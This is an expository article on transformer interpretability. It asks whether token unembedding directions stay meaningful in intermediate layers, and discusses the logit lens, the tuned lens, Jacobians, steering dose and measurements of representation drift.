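# Whether unembedding directions keep their meaning in a transformer's intermediate layers

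## How a token's direction at the last layer could matter earlier

Large language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, a model scores every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Nearly all of these models are transformers, stacks of layers (often a few dozen) that hold a long vector of numbers for each token of the text and revise it layer by layer. Only the two ends of the stack are explicitly tied to tokens. At the bottom, the model looks up a starting vector for each token. At the top, it multiplies its final vector by a fixed matrix with one row per token, so each row gives a direction that stands for one token. Researchers have often used these directions in earlier layers, both to read what a model is computing and to change it, though it is far from obvious that this should work.

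### The residual stream and the unembedding matrix

A transformer keeps one vector at each token position. The vector begins as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table. Every layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the *residual stream*. In the notation of Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*,

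$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ (the *activation*) and $F_\ell(h_\ell)$ is what the layer adds. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron, a small network of neurons that works on one position at a time. For a sense of scale, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, experimented on Gemma-3-4B-it, an open model from Google with 34 layers and 2,560 numbers in each vector.

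After the last layer come two more operations. The final normalisation divides the vector by a number $\sigma$ that grows with its length, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, the gain. (An older variant, LayerNorm, also subtracts the vector's mean.) The *unembedding matrix* then takes the dot product of the result with each of its rows, and each dot product is one token's score. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, show that the gains can move from the normalisation into the rows without altering any score. Writing $u_w$ for token $w$'s row with the gains folded in, and $h_L$ for the activation after the last layer, the score is

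$$z_w = \frac{u_w^\top h_L}{\sigma(h_L)}$$

up to a constant. This $u_w$ is the token's *unembedding direction*.

An unembedding row can point in quite a different direction once the gains are included. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), which works with a 46-layer version of Google's Gemma-2, lists final-normalisation weights from about −1.1 to 81.5, and the model multiplies each coordinate by one plus its weight. The same model has 256,000 tokens but only 4,608 dimensions, so the unembedding directions can't all be at right angles to one another. An edit that raises one token's logit will therefore generally change others too.

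At the last layer, the meaning of $u_w$ is settled because the model uses it to compute token $w$'s score. Adding a small vector $d$ to $h_L$ changes that score in proportion to $u_w^\top d$, if the normalising number stays about the same. For a given length of $d$, the score rises most when $d$ points along $u_w$.

### Why anyone would expect this to hold earlier

Every layer's vector has the same number of coordinates, and each layer adds to the vector it receives. If layer 5 adds a vector and no later layer cancels it, that vector reaches the end pointing the same way. A researcher can therefore apply the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to a layer-5 activation, a technique called the logit lens, and get a score for every token. But the scores may not mean anything, because training compares only the model's final output with real text. Layer 5 doesn't have to represent *Paris*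 along $u_{\text{Paris}}$, as long as some later layer converts its representation by the last layer.

One argument for intermediate layers sharing the unembedding's coordinates is that the network has to end up in them, and the easiest way to get there is to organise concepts in those coordinates all along. In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) describe this as the idea behind the logit lens. They also say that the unembedding matrix is a powerful decoder for late layers but poorly adapted to early and middle ones.

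Elhage and colleagues give some reasons why a model might not economize by using unembedding directions in earlier layers. They found that embeddings and unembeddings together occupied a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to pass each other information in any form. Much of the information at a position may concern tokens other than its own. Some neurons and attention heads also appear to erase what earlier layers have added, so a vector may not survive to the last layer.

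The computer scientist John Hewitt raises a more basic objection in his note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. He accepts that the stream is a sum, but points out that adding a vector at layer $q$ changes the input to every later layer. Each of those layers responds nonlinearly, so the change at the top is not simply the vector that was added. Only at the last layer are the model's log-probabilities linear in the activation (apart from a normalising term). Hewitt concludes that the architecture alone doesn't guarantee that the logit lens is valid in the middle of a model, and that such methods have to be justified by their empirical results. He seems right about the lack of a guarantee. But the additions do give a vector one route by which it can reach the output unchanged. This is a weaker property than linearity, and how much that route matters can be worked out.

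### Readable, effective, used

The claim that a direction means the same thing at layer 10 as at the last layer can be true in three senses, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The direction may be *readable*, meaning that scoring layer-10 activations with $u_w$ puts $w$ near the top where $w$ is relevant and not where it isn't. Testing this requires no intervention on the model, only checking that the right answer ranks high and, as a control, that a wrong answer of the same kind does not. Readability is a correlation. Belrose and colleagues point out that probes (classifiers fitted to activations) can pick up features unrelated to the model's own performance, so they argue that claims about what a direction means need causal experiments.

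The direction $u_w$ may be *effective when written*, meaning that adding it at layer 10 and running the remaining layers moves the output toward $w$. The natural control is to add a random vector of the same length, since any large enough disturbance changes the output somehow. A success doesn't show whether the model ever writes along $u_w$ by itself, or whether the later layers did anything with the addition beyond passing it to the last layer.

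Finally, the model's later layers may *use* the direction. To test this, researchers remove what the model itself has put along the direction, or exchange it for another token's, and look for an effect that merely carrying it forward could not produce. Zahedi and colleagues did this with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma-3-4B-it completes with *Austin*. *Texas* is readable at both the word *Dallas* and the final word, so a reading alone would not distinguish the two positions. Exchanging *Texas* for *California* at *Dallas* makes the model answer *Sacramento*, so something above that point worked out a capital from a state. The same exchange at the final word makes the model say *California*. Both exchanges used token directions corrected for the layer.

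### What a small edit does

Suppose someone adds a small vector $d$ to the activation at layer $\ell$. The later layers form a complicated function of that activation, but for a small enough change any smooth function behaves like a matrix. That matrix is the *Jacobian* $J$: its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which coordinate $i$ at the top changes with coordinate $j$ at layer $\ell$. The activation at the top moves by about $Jd$. Leaving the final normalisation aside, token $w$'s score changes by

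$$\Delta z_w \approx u_w^\top J d = (J^\top u_w)^\top d.$$

The second form is the same number with the brackets moved, and it shows which edit is most effective. Among edits of a given length, the one that points along $J^\top u_w$ has the largest dot product with it. So the most effective direction at layer $\ell$ is the unembedding direction carried back through the transposed Jacobian. The unembedding direction $u_w$ itself is the best choice only if $J^\top u_w$ points the same way.

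A unit edit along $u_w$ changes the word's score by the length of $J^\top u_w$ times the cosine of the angle between $u_w$ and $J^\top u_w$. The best unit edit changes the score by the full length. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the best possible effect that an edit along $u_w$ achieves, so with a cosine of 0.2 the edit has a fifth of that effect. If the cosine is negative, pushing along $u_w$ lowers the word's score.

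Because each layer adds to its input, $J$ has a particular form. A single layer's Jacobian is the identity matrix plus a remainder, and the Jacobian of a stack is the product of these. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, write the product out for three purely linear layers and get eight terms, one for each choice of which layers the signal goes through and which it skips. One term skips all of them. In general

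$$J = I + R,$$

where the identity $I$ is the *direct path*, along which an added vector reaches the top through the residual connections alone, and $R$ is the *indirect path*, everything that later layers compute from the addition. The direct path contributes $u_w^\top d$ to the score whatever the later layers do. This is the grain of truth in borrowing unembedding directions: along the direct path, $u_w$ is the best direction at every layer.

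The decomposition holds when the edit and the output are at the same token position. Residual connections carry information only within a position, so attention has to move it between positions. If someone edits the word *Dallas* and measures the model's prediction at the next word, *is*, there is no identity term and the whole effect goes through $R$. The case for $u_w$ is therefore weakest when the edit and the output are at different positions.

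A model with two dimensions and two tokens shows how these pieces interact. Take

$$u_A = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad u_B = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad J = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 2\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The later layers cancel half of anything written along $u_A$, and for any component along $u_B$ they add one twice as large along $u_A$. Writing along token B's direction at the earlier layer therefore promotes token A at the output. Carrying $u_A$ back through these layers gives $J^\top u_A = (0.5, 2)$, a vector of length about 2.06 that points mostly along $u_B$. Its cosine with $u_A$ is about 0.24.

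| Unit edit along | A's score, direct path | A's score, indirect path | A's score, total | B's score, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_A$ | +1.00 | −0.50 | +0.50 | 0 |
| $J^\top u_A$ | +0.24 | +1.82 | +2.06 | +0.97 |

The edit along $u_A$ is about a quarter as strong as the best one, as expected from the cosine, but it still raises A's score and doesn't change B's. The stronger edit raises A mainly by writing B, which the later layers then use to produce A, so it also raises B's score. An edit along a direction that is far from optimal can therefore still work, and with fewer side effects.

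The better edit depends on whether its length is limited. At equal length, the edit along $J^\top u_A$ produces a wider gap between A and B, about 1.09 compared with 0.5 for the edit along $u_A$. If length is not limited, an edit of length 4 along $u_A$ raises A's score by 2 and leaves B's unchanged, assuming the linear approximation holds for an edit that large. The change in any other token's score can be predicted in the same way, as the dot product of the edit with that token's carried-back direction. Murphy and Brostow give the example that pushing a model toward *dog* should raise *puppy* more than *carburetor*.

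This account is limited partly because the Jacobian is computed for one activation on one text. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues stress in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) that it describes the model only near that activation. The usual practical remedy is to average over many texts, but the resulting matrix need not resemble any of the matrices averaged. Edits also tend to push activations to values that real text never produces. Mackey and colleagues note that the Jacobian depends partly on how the model behaves at such values, and that it is hard to guarantee anything about that behaviour.

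The account predicts, without any need to measure individual words, that $u_w$ should be closer to the best direction near the top of the model, because fewer layers remain and $J$ should be closer to the identity. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a second reason for $J$ to be closer to the identity there. In most current models each layer first normalises its input, so the longer the activation, the less a given small change to it alters what the layer computes. The paper's bound on the Jacobian's size contains a remainder that shrinks as the spread of the activation's values grows, and those values grow with depth. Its plots of average Jacobians for individual layers of Meta's LLaMA2-7B show that those of the deep layers are close to the identity. This doesn't make $u_w$ a good direction in the early layers, because the remainders from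 dozens of layers compound before the signal reaches the top.

### Dose

An edit has a size as well as a direction, and the number that matters is usually its size relative to the activation it changes, its *dose*. Zahedi and colleagues push an activation $h$ toward a word with the rule

$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h\rVert\, \hat d,$$

where $\hat d$ has length one, so $\alpha$ is the dose. The reason for measuring it this way is the normalisation at the start of each layer. Since a layer works on a rescaled copy of the stream, its output depends on where the activation points and hardly at all on how long it is. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes the stream's magnitude as "close to free in the forward direction". What an edit changes, as far as the next layer is concerned, is the angle. A perpendicular edit with a dose of 0.1 turns the activation by about 6 degrees, and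 one with a dose of 1 turns it by 45.

A dose of 1 is common. Zahedi and colleagues use it for their pushes, and Murphy and Brostow add vectors with the median activation's length to every position from the sixteenth on. These edits are larger than the Jacobian approximation assumes. The first-order account can suggest a direction for them, but testing that direction requires running the model.

Activations usually get longer from layer to layer, which complicates comparisons between layers. Figliolia and Millidge explain the growth geometrically. Adding a vector at right angles to the stream makes the stream longer, adding one that points partly the same way makes it longer still, and in a space with thousands of dimensions successive additions are unlikely to keep pointing against it. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that, over the layers it analysed, activations grew by a factor of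 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base.

An edit of fixed absolute length becomes a smaller dose as the activation grows. If the edit vector is as long as the activation at the start of the Qwen range, its dose is 1 there and about 0.23 at the end. A researcher who tries one vector at every layer and finds that it works best early may only have found where the dose was highest.

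Keeping the dose constant removes that problem but leaves a subtler one, because the two paths depend on different quantities. The indirect path begins with the next layers' computations, which depend on the dose where the edit is made. The direct path carries the vector at its original length to the final normalisation, which divides by the length of the stream at the top. If the stream has grown by a factor of 4.4 in between, a push that began at a dose of 1 makes up less than a quarter of the final length. So at equal dose, the direct effect is larger for later edits. If a push with $u_w$ works from an early layer, either its direct effect was strong enough despite this dilution, or the layers in between contributed.

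The residual stream does not have to grow longer with depth. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that rescales its residual stream according to the number of additions so far, to keep its length steady. In such a model, a vector added at an early layer should keep its direction through later layers but get shorter.

Absolute vector lengths are even less comparable between models than between layers. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) measures function vectors, which are directions that make a model carry out a task such as naming antonyms. Their average length is about 280 in Gemma-2 and about 10 to 13 in Mistral. If a paper reports adding a vector of length 50, readers learn very little unless it also reports the length of the activation.

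### Directions computed from activations

An unembedding direction comes from the model's weights, and so does its carried-back version, apart from the texts needed to estimate the Jacobian. Both are *token-derived*. The main alternative is to run the model on chosen prompts and compute an *activation-derived* direction from the vectors that appear at the layer of interest. The standard recipe is a *difference of means*: average the activations over prompts that involve a concept, average them over prompts that don't, and subtract,

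$$v = \operatorname{mean}(h_\ell \mid \text{concept}) - \operatorname{mean}(h_\ell \mid \text{no concept}).$$

Subtracting the activations for one set of prompts from those for another removes what the sets share and leaves what distinguishes them. *MicroLens* takes the difference between the activations for just two prompts. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* computes a vector for each of 171 emotions by taking the mean activation for that emotion and subtracting the mean over all of them.

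A difference of means is computed from the model's activations at a given layer, so it doesn't require assuming that layer 10, for example, shares coordinates with the unembedding matrix. It can also represent concepts that no single token names. But it includes anything else that differs between the two sets of prompts, such as topic or style. To remove some of this, the emotion study finds the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text and subtracts them from its vectors.

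The difference of means also describes where activations lie, not how the output responds when they are changed. In the two-token model above, if prompts about A differ from other prompts only along $u_A$, the difference of means is parallel to $u_A$, but the edit that raises A most still points mostly along $u_B$. Finally, the length of an activation-derived vector can vary by layer. The emotion vectors get longer almost steadily with depth and are longest at the final layer, while $u_w$ has the same length at every layer. A fair comparison between the two kinds of direction therefore requires choosing the size of each edit explicitly instead of using the vectors' original lengths.

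## The logit lens, its failures and the drift measured by the tuned lens

In August 2020 a researcher writing under the name nostalgebraist posted *interpreting GPT*, which introduced the logit lens, although a commenter later pointed out that a paper on BERT, an earlier transformer from Google, had used essentially the same technique a few months before. The lens's readings often made sense in the intermediate layers of OpenAI's GPT-2, but the lens then failed on several other models. Attempts to explain and repair those failures produced some of the first measurements of how representations change from layer to layer.

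### Reading GPT-2 layer by layer

The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, 1,600 numbers in each vector and 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. The post's main example runs this model on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and charts the top-scoring token at each position for every second layer. Some very early layers gave nonsense, while others gave wrong but plausible words. After "GPT-3, an", the early readings included *enormous* and *massive*. After "model with 175", the lens gave *million* at an earlier layer, but the model's final prediction was a comma. The correct word was *billion*. The model's final choice was usually among the top candidates by the middle layers, and the later layers mostly refined their order.

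GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the lens can also detect the *input* token. Before the first layer, it returns that token. After the first layer, its readings already looked more like the model's final output than like the input. The post's author had expected the input to fade gradually as the prediction took shape, but concluded from these readings that GPT-2 converts its input into a prediction almost immediately.

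That conclusion turned out to depend on the yardstick, the KL divergence between two probability distributions $p$ and $q$:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree and grows when $q$ gives little probability to tokens that $p$ favours, so swapping $p$ and $q$ changes the result. After commenters pointed out this asymmetry, nostalgebraist added plots that measured from the input instead of the output. The jump after the first layer was still there but far smaller. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of some 50,000, so the layers hadn't erased it, although a token at rank 800, for example, isn't readable in any useful sense.

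Another example shows that a low rank is weak evidence that the model lacks information about a token. The text contained the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. At the second occurrence GPT-2 correctly predicted *plasma*, but the word appeared in the lens output only in the very last layers. The model must have kept the information needed to copy the word somewhere in its activations, whether or not it lay along $u_{\text{plasma}}$.

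### Why the layers might share coordinates

A model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 and still be unreadable with the logit lens if each layer rotated the whole vector before doing anything else and the next layer compensated for the rotation. The post gives two reasons why training doesn't produce such a model. Residual connections make it very easy for a layer to leave the vector unchanged, so the coordinates stay the same unless there is some reason to change them. Training also usually includes *weight decay*, a penalty on the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over a few large ones. (A change of size 1 adds 1 to the penalty if a single layer makes it, but only 0.1 in total if it is spread over ten layers in steps of 0.1.) Both reasons suggest that a transformer turns its input into its output gradually and in one set of coordinates.

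Belrose and colleagues later took Pythia 6.9B, an open research model, and replaced each of its 32 layers in turn with the identity, so that the vector passed through unchanged. Removing the first layer badly damaged the model's predictions, but removing any other single layer made almost no difference. If every layer rotated the whole residual stream, removing one would leave all the later layers working in the wrong coordinates, so that explanation seems ruled out, at least for this model. The special role of the first layer also fits the jump in GPT-2.

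*Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the activations. For most samples, activations at adjacent layers have a high cosine similarity, and the paper argues that residual connections prevent rotations between layers, whereas a network without them can rotate its activations freely. This is decent evidence about the vector as a whole but weaker evidence about any particular token, because a few large components can dominate the cosine while smaller ones change direction.

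### Models on which the lens failed

In 2021 nostalgebraist tried the lens on other models, including GPT-Neo, an open replication of GPT-3, where it extracted almost nothing. A modified version did better. It runs the model's last layer on the intermediate activation before scoring it, which amounts to replacing $h_\ell$ with

$$h_\ell + F_{\text{last}}(h_\ell).$$

This version includes any conversion in the last layer that the unembedding matrix depends on. The fix only partly worked. Belrose and colleagues show an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which the readings are still uninterpretable before layer 21.

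Contributors to a forum thread, *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, discussed what was wrong with a smaller, 125-million-parameter version of the model. One suspected that the residual stream was in a completely different basis until the last layer. Another looked at the embedding matrix and found that the token vectors share a large constant offset. The vectors have an average length of 11.4, and their mean vector has length 11. Subtracting the mean vector reduced the average cosine similarity between two tokens' vectors from 0.93 to 0.0024.

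An offset can ruin a reading without turning any direction. Suppose every activation at a layer contains the same vector $c$, so that $h = c + x$ and only $x$ depends on the text. Leaving normalisation aside, token $w$'s score is

$$u_w^\top h = u_w^\top c + u_w^\top x.$$

The term $u_w^\top c$ adds a fixed amount to each token's logit. If it is large enough, the same few tokens rank highest for any text, even though $u_w^\top x$ may still rank the tokens sensibly. One contributor saw a similar failure when reading GPT-Neo's embeddings, where the lens always returned the token with the longest vector. The offset was measured only in the embeddings, so the thread's evidence suggests, but does not establish, that it causes the failure in the middle layers.

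Belrose and colleagues measured the logit lens's bias toward some tokens in the middle layers. They averaged the lens's probabilities over a large body of text, averaged the model's final probabilities over the same text, and computed the KL divergence between the two averages. An unbiased lens would score zero. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the average final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of vastly different size, differ by 0.0068 bits. A bias that large makes it hard to interpret changes in the lens's output between layers as the model revising its prediction in response to the text, since much of the change can be predicted without seeing the text.

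The logit lens failed differently on BLOOM and OPT 125M, two open models from 2022. In more than half of their layers, the top reading was often the input token. This is a failure only if the lens is supposed to show predictions. A researcher who reads *dog* at the word *dog* may have found a direction that does represent *dog*, but as the word the model has just read rather than as a prediction. In a model that uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, an embedding that persists from layer to layer would give this reading. The logit lens doesn't show whether a direction represents the input token or a predicted one.

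### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens in 2023 as a repair. Their starting point was what the logit lens leaves out. The vector at the top of the model is

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1} F_k(h_k),$$

and the logit lens sets the whole sum to zero. But if the later layers add something with a nonzero average, then zero is an odd value to put in its place, and the final normalisation and unembedding receive a kind of vector that they never see in normal use. A learned constant $b_\ell$ would fix that. To allow for changes in how the layers lay out information, they also added a learned matrix $A_\ell$:

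$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Written out for a single token, the score is

$$z_w = \frac{(A_\ell^\top u_w)^\top h_\ell + u_w^\top b_\ell}{\sigma(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)}$$

up to a constant. The tuned lens therefore gives each token a new direction at each layer, $A_\ell^\top u_w$, and a fixed head start, $u_w^\top b_\ell$. The direction has the same form as the carried-back direction $J^\top u_w$, but $A_\ell$, unlike the Jacobian, is whatever matrix best predicts the output from activations that nobody has changed.

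Training chooses $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the average of

$$D_{KL}(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,p_{\text{lens}}),$$

where $p_{\text{final}}$ is the model's own prediction. Using the model's prediction as the target, and not the true next word, removes any reward for learning things that the model itself hasn't learned. The matrix starts as the identity, so an untrained tuned lens is just the logit lens. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of lenses takes less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

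On the models Belrose and colleagues tested, the tuned lens had much lower bias and perplexity (a measure of how badly predictions fit real text) than the logit lens. It also gave plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, so the fine-tuning seems to have changed the layout of the residual stream very little.

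The tuned lens also made it possible to test whether GPT-2 was readable because of its shared matrix. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of OLMo-1B, one with a shared matrix and one with separate matrices. In the separate version, a token's starting vector is almost unrelated to its row in the unembedding matrix (the average cosine is 0.012), while in the shared version the two are identical. Yet the shared version's early layers suited the unembedding worse. After training, the tuned lens at the input layer was still 9.2 bits away from the model's output in the shared version and 7.0 bits away in the separate one, and the gap closed only gradually over the following layers. The two versions also differed in their training data, but Lopardo and colleagues report higher early divergence for shared matrices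 in other model families too. Starting in the unembedding's coordinates evidently doesn't make a model's early layers easier to read as predictions.

### Drift in Pythia 12B

To justify the matrix $A_\ell$, Belrose and colleagues looked at the covariance of activations in Pythia 12B. A layer's covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies over many texts, and which coordinates vary together. They compared the matrices $C$ and $C'$ of two layers by

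$$\frac{\sum_{ij} C_{ij}C'_{ij}}{\lVert C\rVert_F\,\lVert C'\rVert_F},$$

which is ordinary cosine similarity with each matrix treated as one long list of numbers. The overall size of the activations cancels out, so their growth with depth doesn't affect the result.

At first, two coordinates with enormous variance hid most other patterns in the comparison. They appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance from there on. Such outliers are common in transformers, and they are also a problem for the logit lens, which may rely on a coordinate that is large in some layers and missing in others. With the two outliers removed, the covariance changed more smoothly across layers, and matrices from layers farther apart were less similar. The last layer's covariance often differed sharply from those before it.

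*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* also applied lenses trained on one layer to other layers and measured how much worse their predictions became. This *transfer penalty* was small between neighbouring layers and tended to be larger between layers whose hidden states had less similar covariances (the rank correlation between penalty and similarity was −0.78). It was larger when a lens trained on a layer with outlier dimensions was applied to a layer without them than in the reverse direction.

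Belrose and colleagues call this *representation drift*, and say that different layers may represent the same feature differently. But the covariance evidence can't show that the directions for individual tokens rotate through successive layers.

Take a residual stream with just two pieces of information in it, one along $u_A$ and one along $u_B$, at right angles and independent of each other. At an early layer the first has variance 4 and the second has variance 1. At a later layer the numbers are the other way round. The covariance matrices are

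$$C = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad C' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},$$

and their similarity is 8/17, or about 0.47. Yet both directions mean exactly what they meant before. All that changed is how much the model has to say about each. Something like this should happen in any transformer, because attention brings in new information at every layer.

The similarity can also be perfect when both directions have changed their meaning. Suppose both variances are 1, so the covariance is the identity matrix. If the later layer stores A's information along $u_B$ and B's along $u_A$, the covariance is still the identity and the similarity is 1.

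Transfer penalties bear more directly on whether unembedding directions keep their meaning, since they show that a readout fitted to one layer works less well at another. But each tuned lens includes a constant fitted to its own layer, so part of the penalty could come from using the wrong layer's constant. The correlation of −0.78 between covariance similarity and transfer penalty is also limited evidence of a causal link, because similarity falls and the penalty rises as layers get further apart, so the two would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

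### Following individual directions

Tracking one concept at a time gives more direct evidence. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trained a *crosscoder* on all the layers of an 18-layer model. A crosscoder describes activations as combinations of learned features and gives each feature a separate direction at every layer, so it can find features whose directions change between layers. Most features' directions were much more stable than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature remained strong. Some features kept nearly the same direction wherever they were present, while others persisted through the whole model but changed direction rapidly.

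Lindsey and colleagues also suggested a mechanism. They compared the directions of features just before a multilayer perceptron with their directions in its output, and found only a weak positive correlation. These perceptrons seem to pass many features on without transforming them much, but write them along a different axis.

They presented this as preliminary work. *fmxcoders*, a later conference paper (2026), shows that in standard crosscoders only one or two layers, on average, effectively determine whether a feature is active. The direction a crosscoder assigns to a distant layer could therefore belong to something that merely tends to occur alongside the feature.

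Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, used a simpler method on a larger scale. For 17 concepts (formality and credibility, for example) in 29 models, he computed a difference of means at every layer from the same pairs of sentences. He then took the range of layers around the point where the two kinds of sentence were best separated, and compared the direction at the start of that range with the direction at the end. The mean cosine was 0.285, and it was below 0.5 in 91.5% of cases. Noise in the estimates would have left it at about 0.970, so the change is real. (These figures come from a revised version of the paper, which withdraws several claims made in the first.)

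A cosine of 0.285 between Henry's directions means they are more than 70 degrees apart, but the original direction need not have rotated. Henry estimates each layer's direction separately, and a difference of means includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of sentences. Suppose the difference at the start of the range is $d$, and later layers leave $d$ unchanged but add a perpendicular component about 3.4 times as long. The cosine between the old and new differences is then about 0.28. Similarly, a word that is readable along $u_w$ stays readable there, apart from the effect of the final normalisation, if later layers only add components perpendicular to $u_w$, but not if they move the word's information to another direction. Measurements of the angle alone can't distinguish these cases.

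In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single sparse autoencoder on all layers at once. Like a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder describes activations in terms of learned features, but this one had to use the same direction for a feature at every layer. They expected that undoing the drift by first translating each layer with its tuned lens would line up the layers' coordinates and let features stay active across more of them. For a single token, features did spread over more layers. But their main measure of spread over many tokens fell from 54–88% of the maximum without the translation to about 40% with it. So the tuned lens doesn't simply correct a change of coordinates that all features share.

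### An almost unchanged matrix in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The tuned lens's matrix $A_\ell$ offers another way to check for rotation. If tokens' directions in an early layer are rotated versions of their unembedding directions, $A_\ell$ should contain that rotation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) measured this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The cosine between a token's tuned-lens direction $A_\ell^\top u_w$ and its unembedding direction $u_w$ averaged about 0.9 between layers 0 and 33 (layers are numbered from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth).

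The readings from the two lenses still differed widely in this range. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the constant $b_\ell$, the difference almost disappeared. The matrix contributed almost nothing, and the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant, which is the same for every text. A constant can improve predictions considerably by raising the scores of common tokens and cancelling the fixed advantages that the logit lens gives some tokens. So a tuned lens outperforming the logit lens in early layers is not, by itself, evidence that directions have rotated there.

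A near-identity matrix in the first third of the model may mean that the coordinates agree, or that no correction improved the predictions much, so it does not show that the unembedding directions are correct there. Gurnee and colleagues found that none of the lenses they tried gave meaningful readings at those depths. Training also favours a near-identity matrix because, as Lawson and colleagues point out, the standard implementation writes the matrix as the identity plus a correction, and weight decay shrinks the correction toward zero. If an early activation contains little that a linear map can use to predict the output, the matrix will stay close to the identity. *Steerable but Not Decodable* gives some support to this explanation. Its simplified tuned lens made larger corrections in the later layers of all the models tested, although those layers should be the closest to the unembedding.

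### Does the model depend on the same directions?

The evidence so far comes from decoding hidden states. Belrose and colleagues also ran two causal tests to find out whether the directions that affect the tuned lens's output also affect the model's output, and whether they do so in the same way.

For the first test they defined the *influence* of a direction $v$ on any function $f$ of the activation as

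$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{KL}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\big],$$

where $r(h,v)$ replaces the activation's component along $v$ with its average over the dataset. The average is a safer replacement than zero, because a component may act as a constant that later layers rely on. Their method, *causal basis extraction*, searches for the direction with the most influence on the tuned lens, then for the most influential direction at right angles to that one, and so on. They then erased each direction from the model's own activations, ran the remaining layers, and measured the effect on the output.

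At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens had a rank correlation of 0.89 with its influence on the model. No direction was important to the lens but unimportant to the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive overall, and erasing even the least influential directions changed its output by at least 0.002 bits.

This result rules out the worry that the tuned lens depends on features the model ignores. It is weaker evidence about individual tokens, because the search finds the directions that matter most to the whole output distribution, and these need not match any token's unembedding direction. Variance could also explain part of the agreement, since replacing a component with its average changes the output more when that component varies a lot, whatever function receives the result.

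The second test, *stimulus-response alignment*, is closer to the question of editing. Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions at a layer and replaced the activation's components along them with those from a different, randomly chosen text, at one token position at a time. The *stimulus* is the change in the lens's log-probabilities, and the *response* is the change in the model's final log-probabilities:

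$$S = \log p_{\text{lens}}(h') - \log p_{\text{lens}}(h), \qquad R = \log p_{\text{final}}(h') - \log p_{\text{final}}(h).$$

The alignment is a cosine similarity between $S$ and $R$, with more weight on likely tokens. If it is high, the lens correctly predicts which tokens an edit will promote and which it will suppress.

In Pythia 160M, the alignment rose with depth for both lenses, as expected if the Jacobian gets closer to the identity near the top. It was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. This supports the learned correction, though a model with 160 million parameters is tiny by current standards. The test also does not show whether pushing the hidden state along one chosen word's direction would promote that word, because it changed the hidden state along ten directions at once and took the new values from real text.

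### Skipping to the answer

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it can hide intermediate steps. One of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts requires Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out *Mars* before answering *red*. The logit lens shows both words in the upper layers. The tuned lens ranks *red* first from layer 38 onward, and *Mars* appears only at lower ranks, if at all. On a prompt containing the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein, the tuned lens shows the next letter of the sequence.

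The loss doesn't discourage this. Suppose that whenever the model represents *Mars* at some layer in a question about colour, it later outputs *red*. Training can then lower the loss by giving $A_\ell^\top u_{\text{red}}$ a component along whatever encodes *Mars*. The lens will then output *red* at a layer where the model hasn't computed it yet, which predicts the final output very well but misdescribes the layer. Gurnee and colleagues confirm that the tuned lens predicts the model's next token better than the other lenses at every depth.

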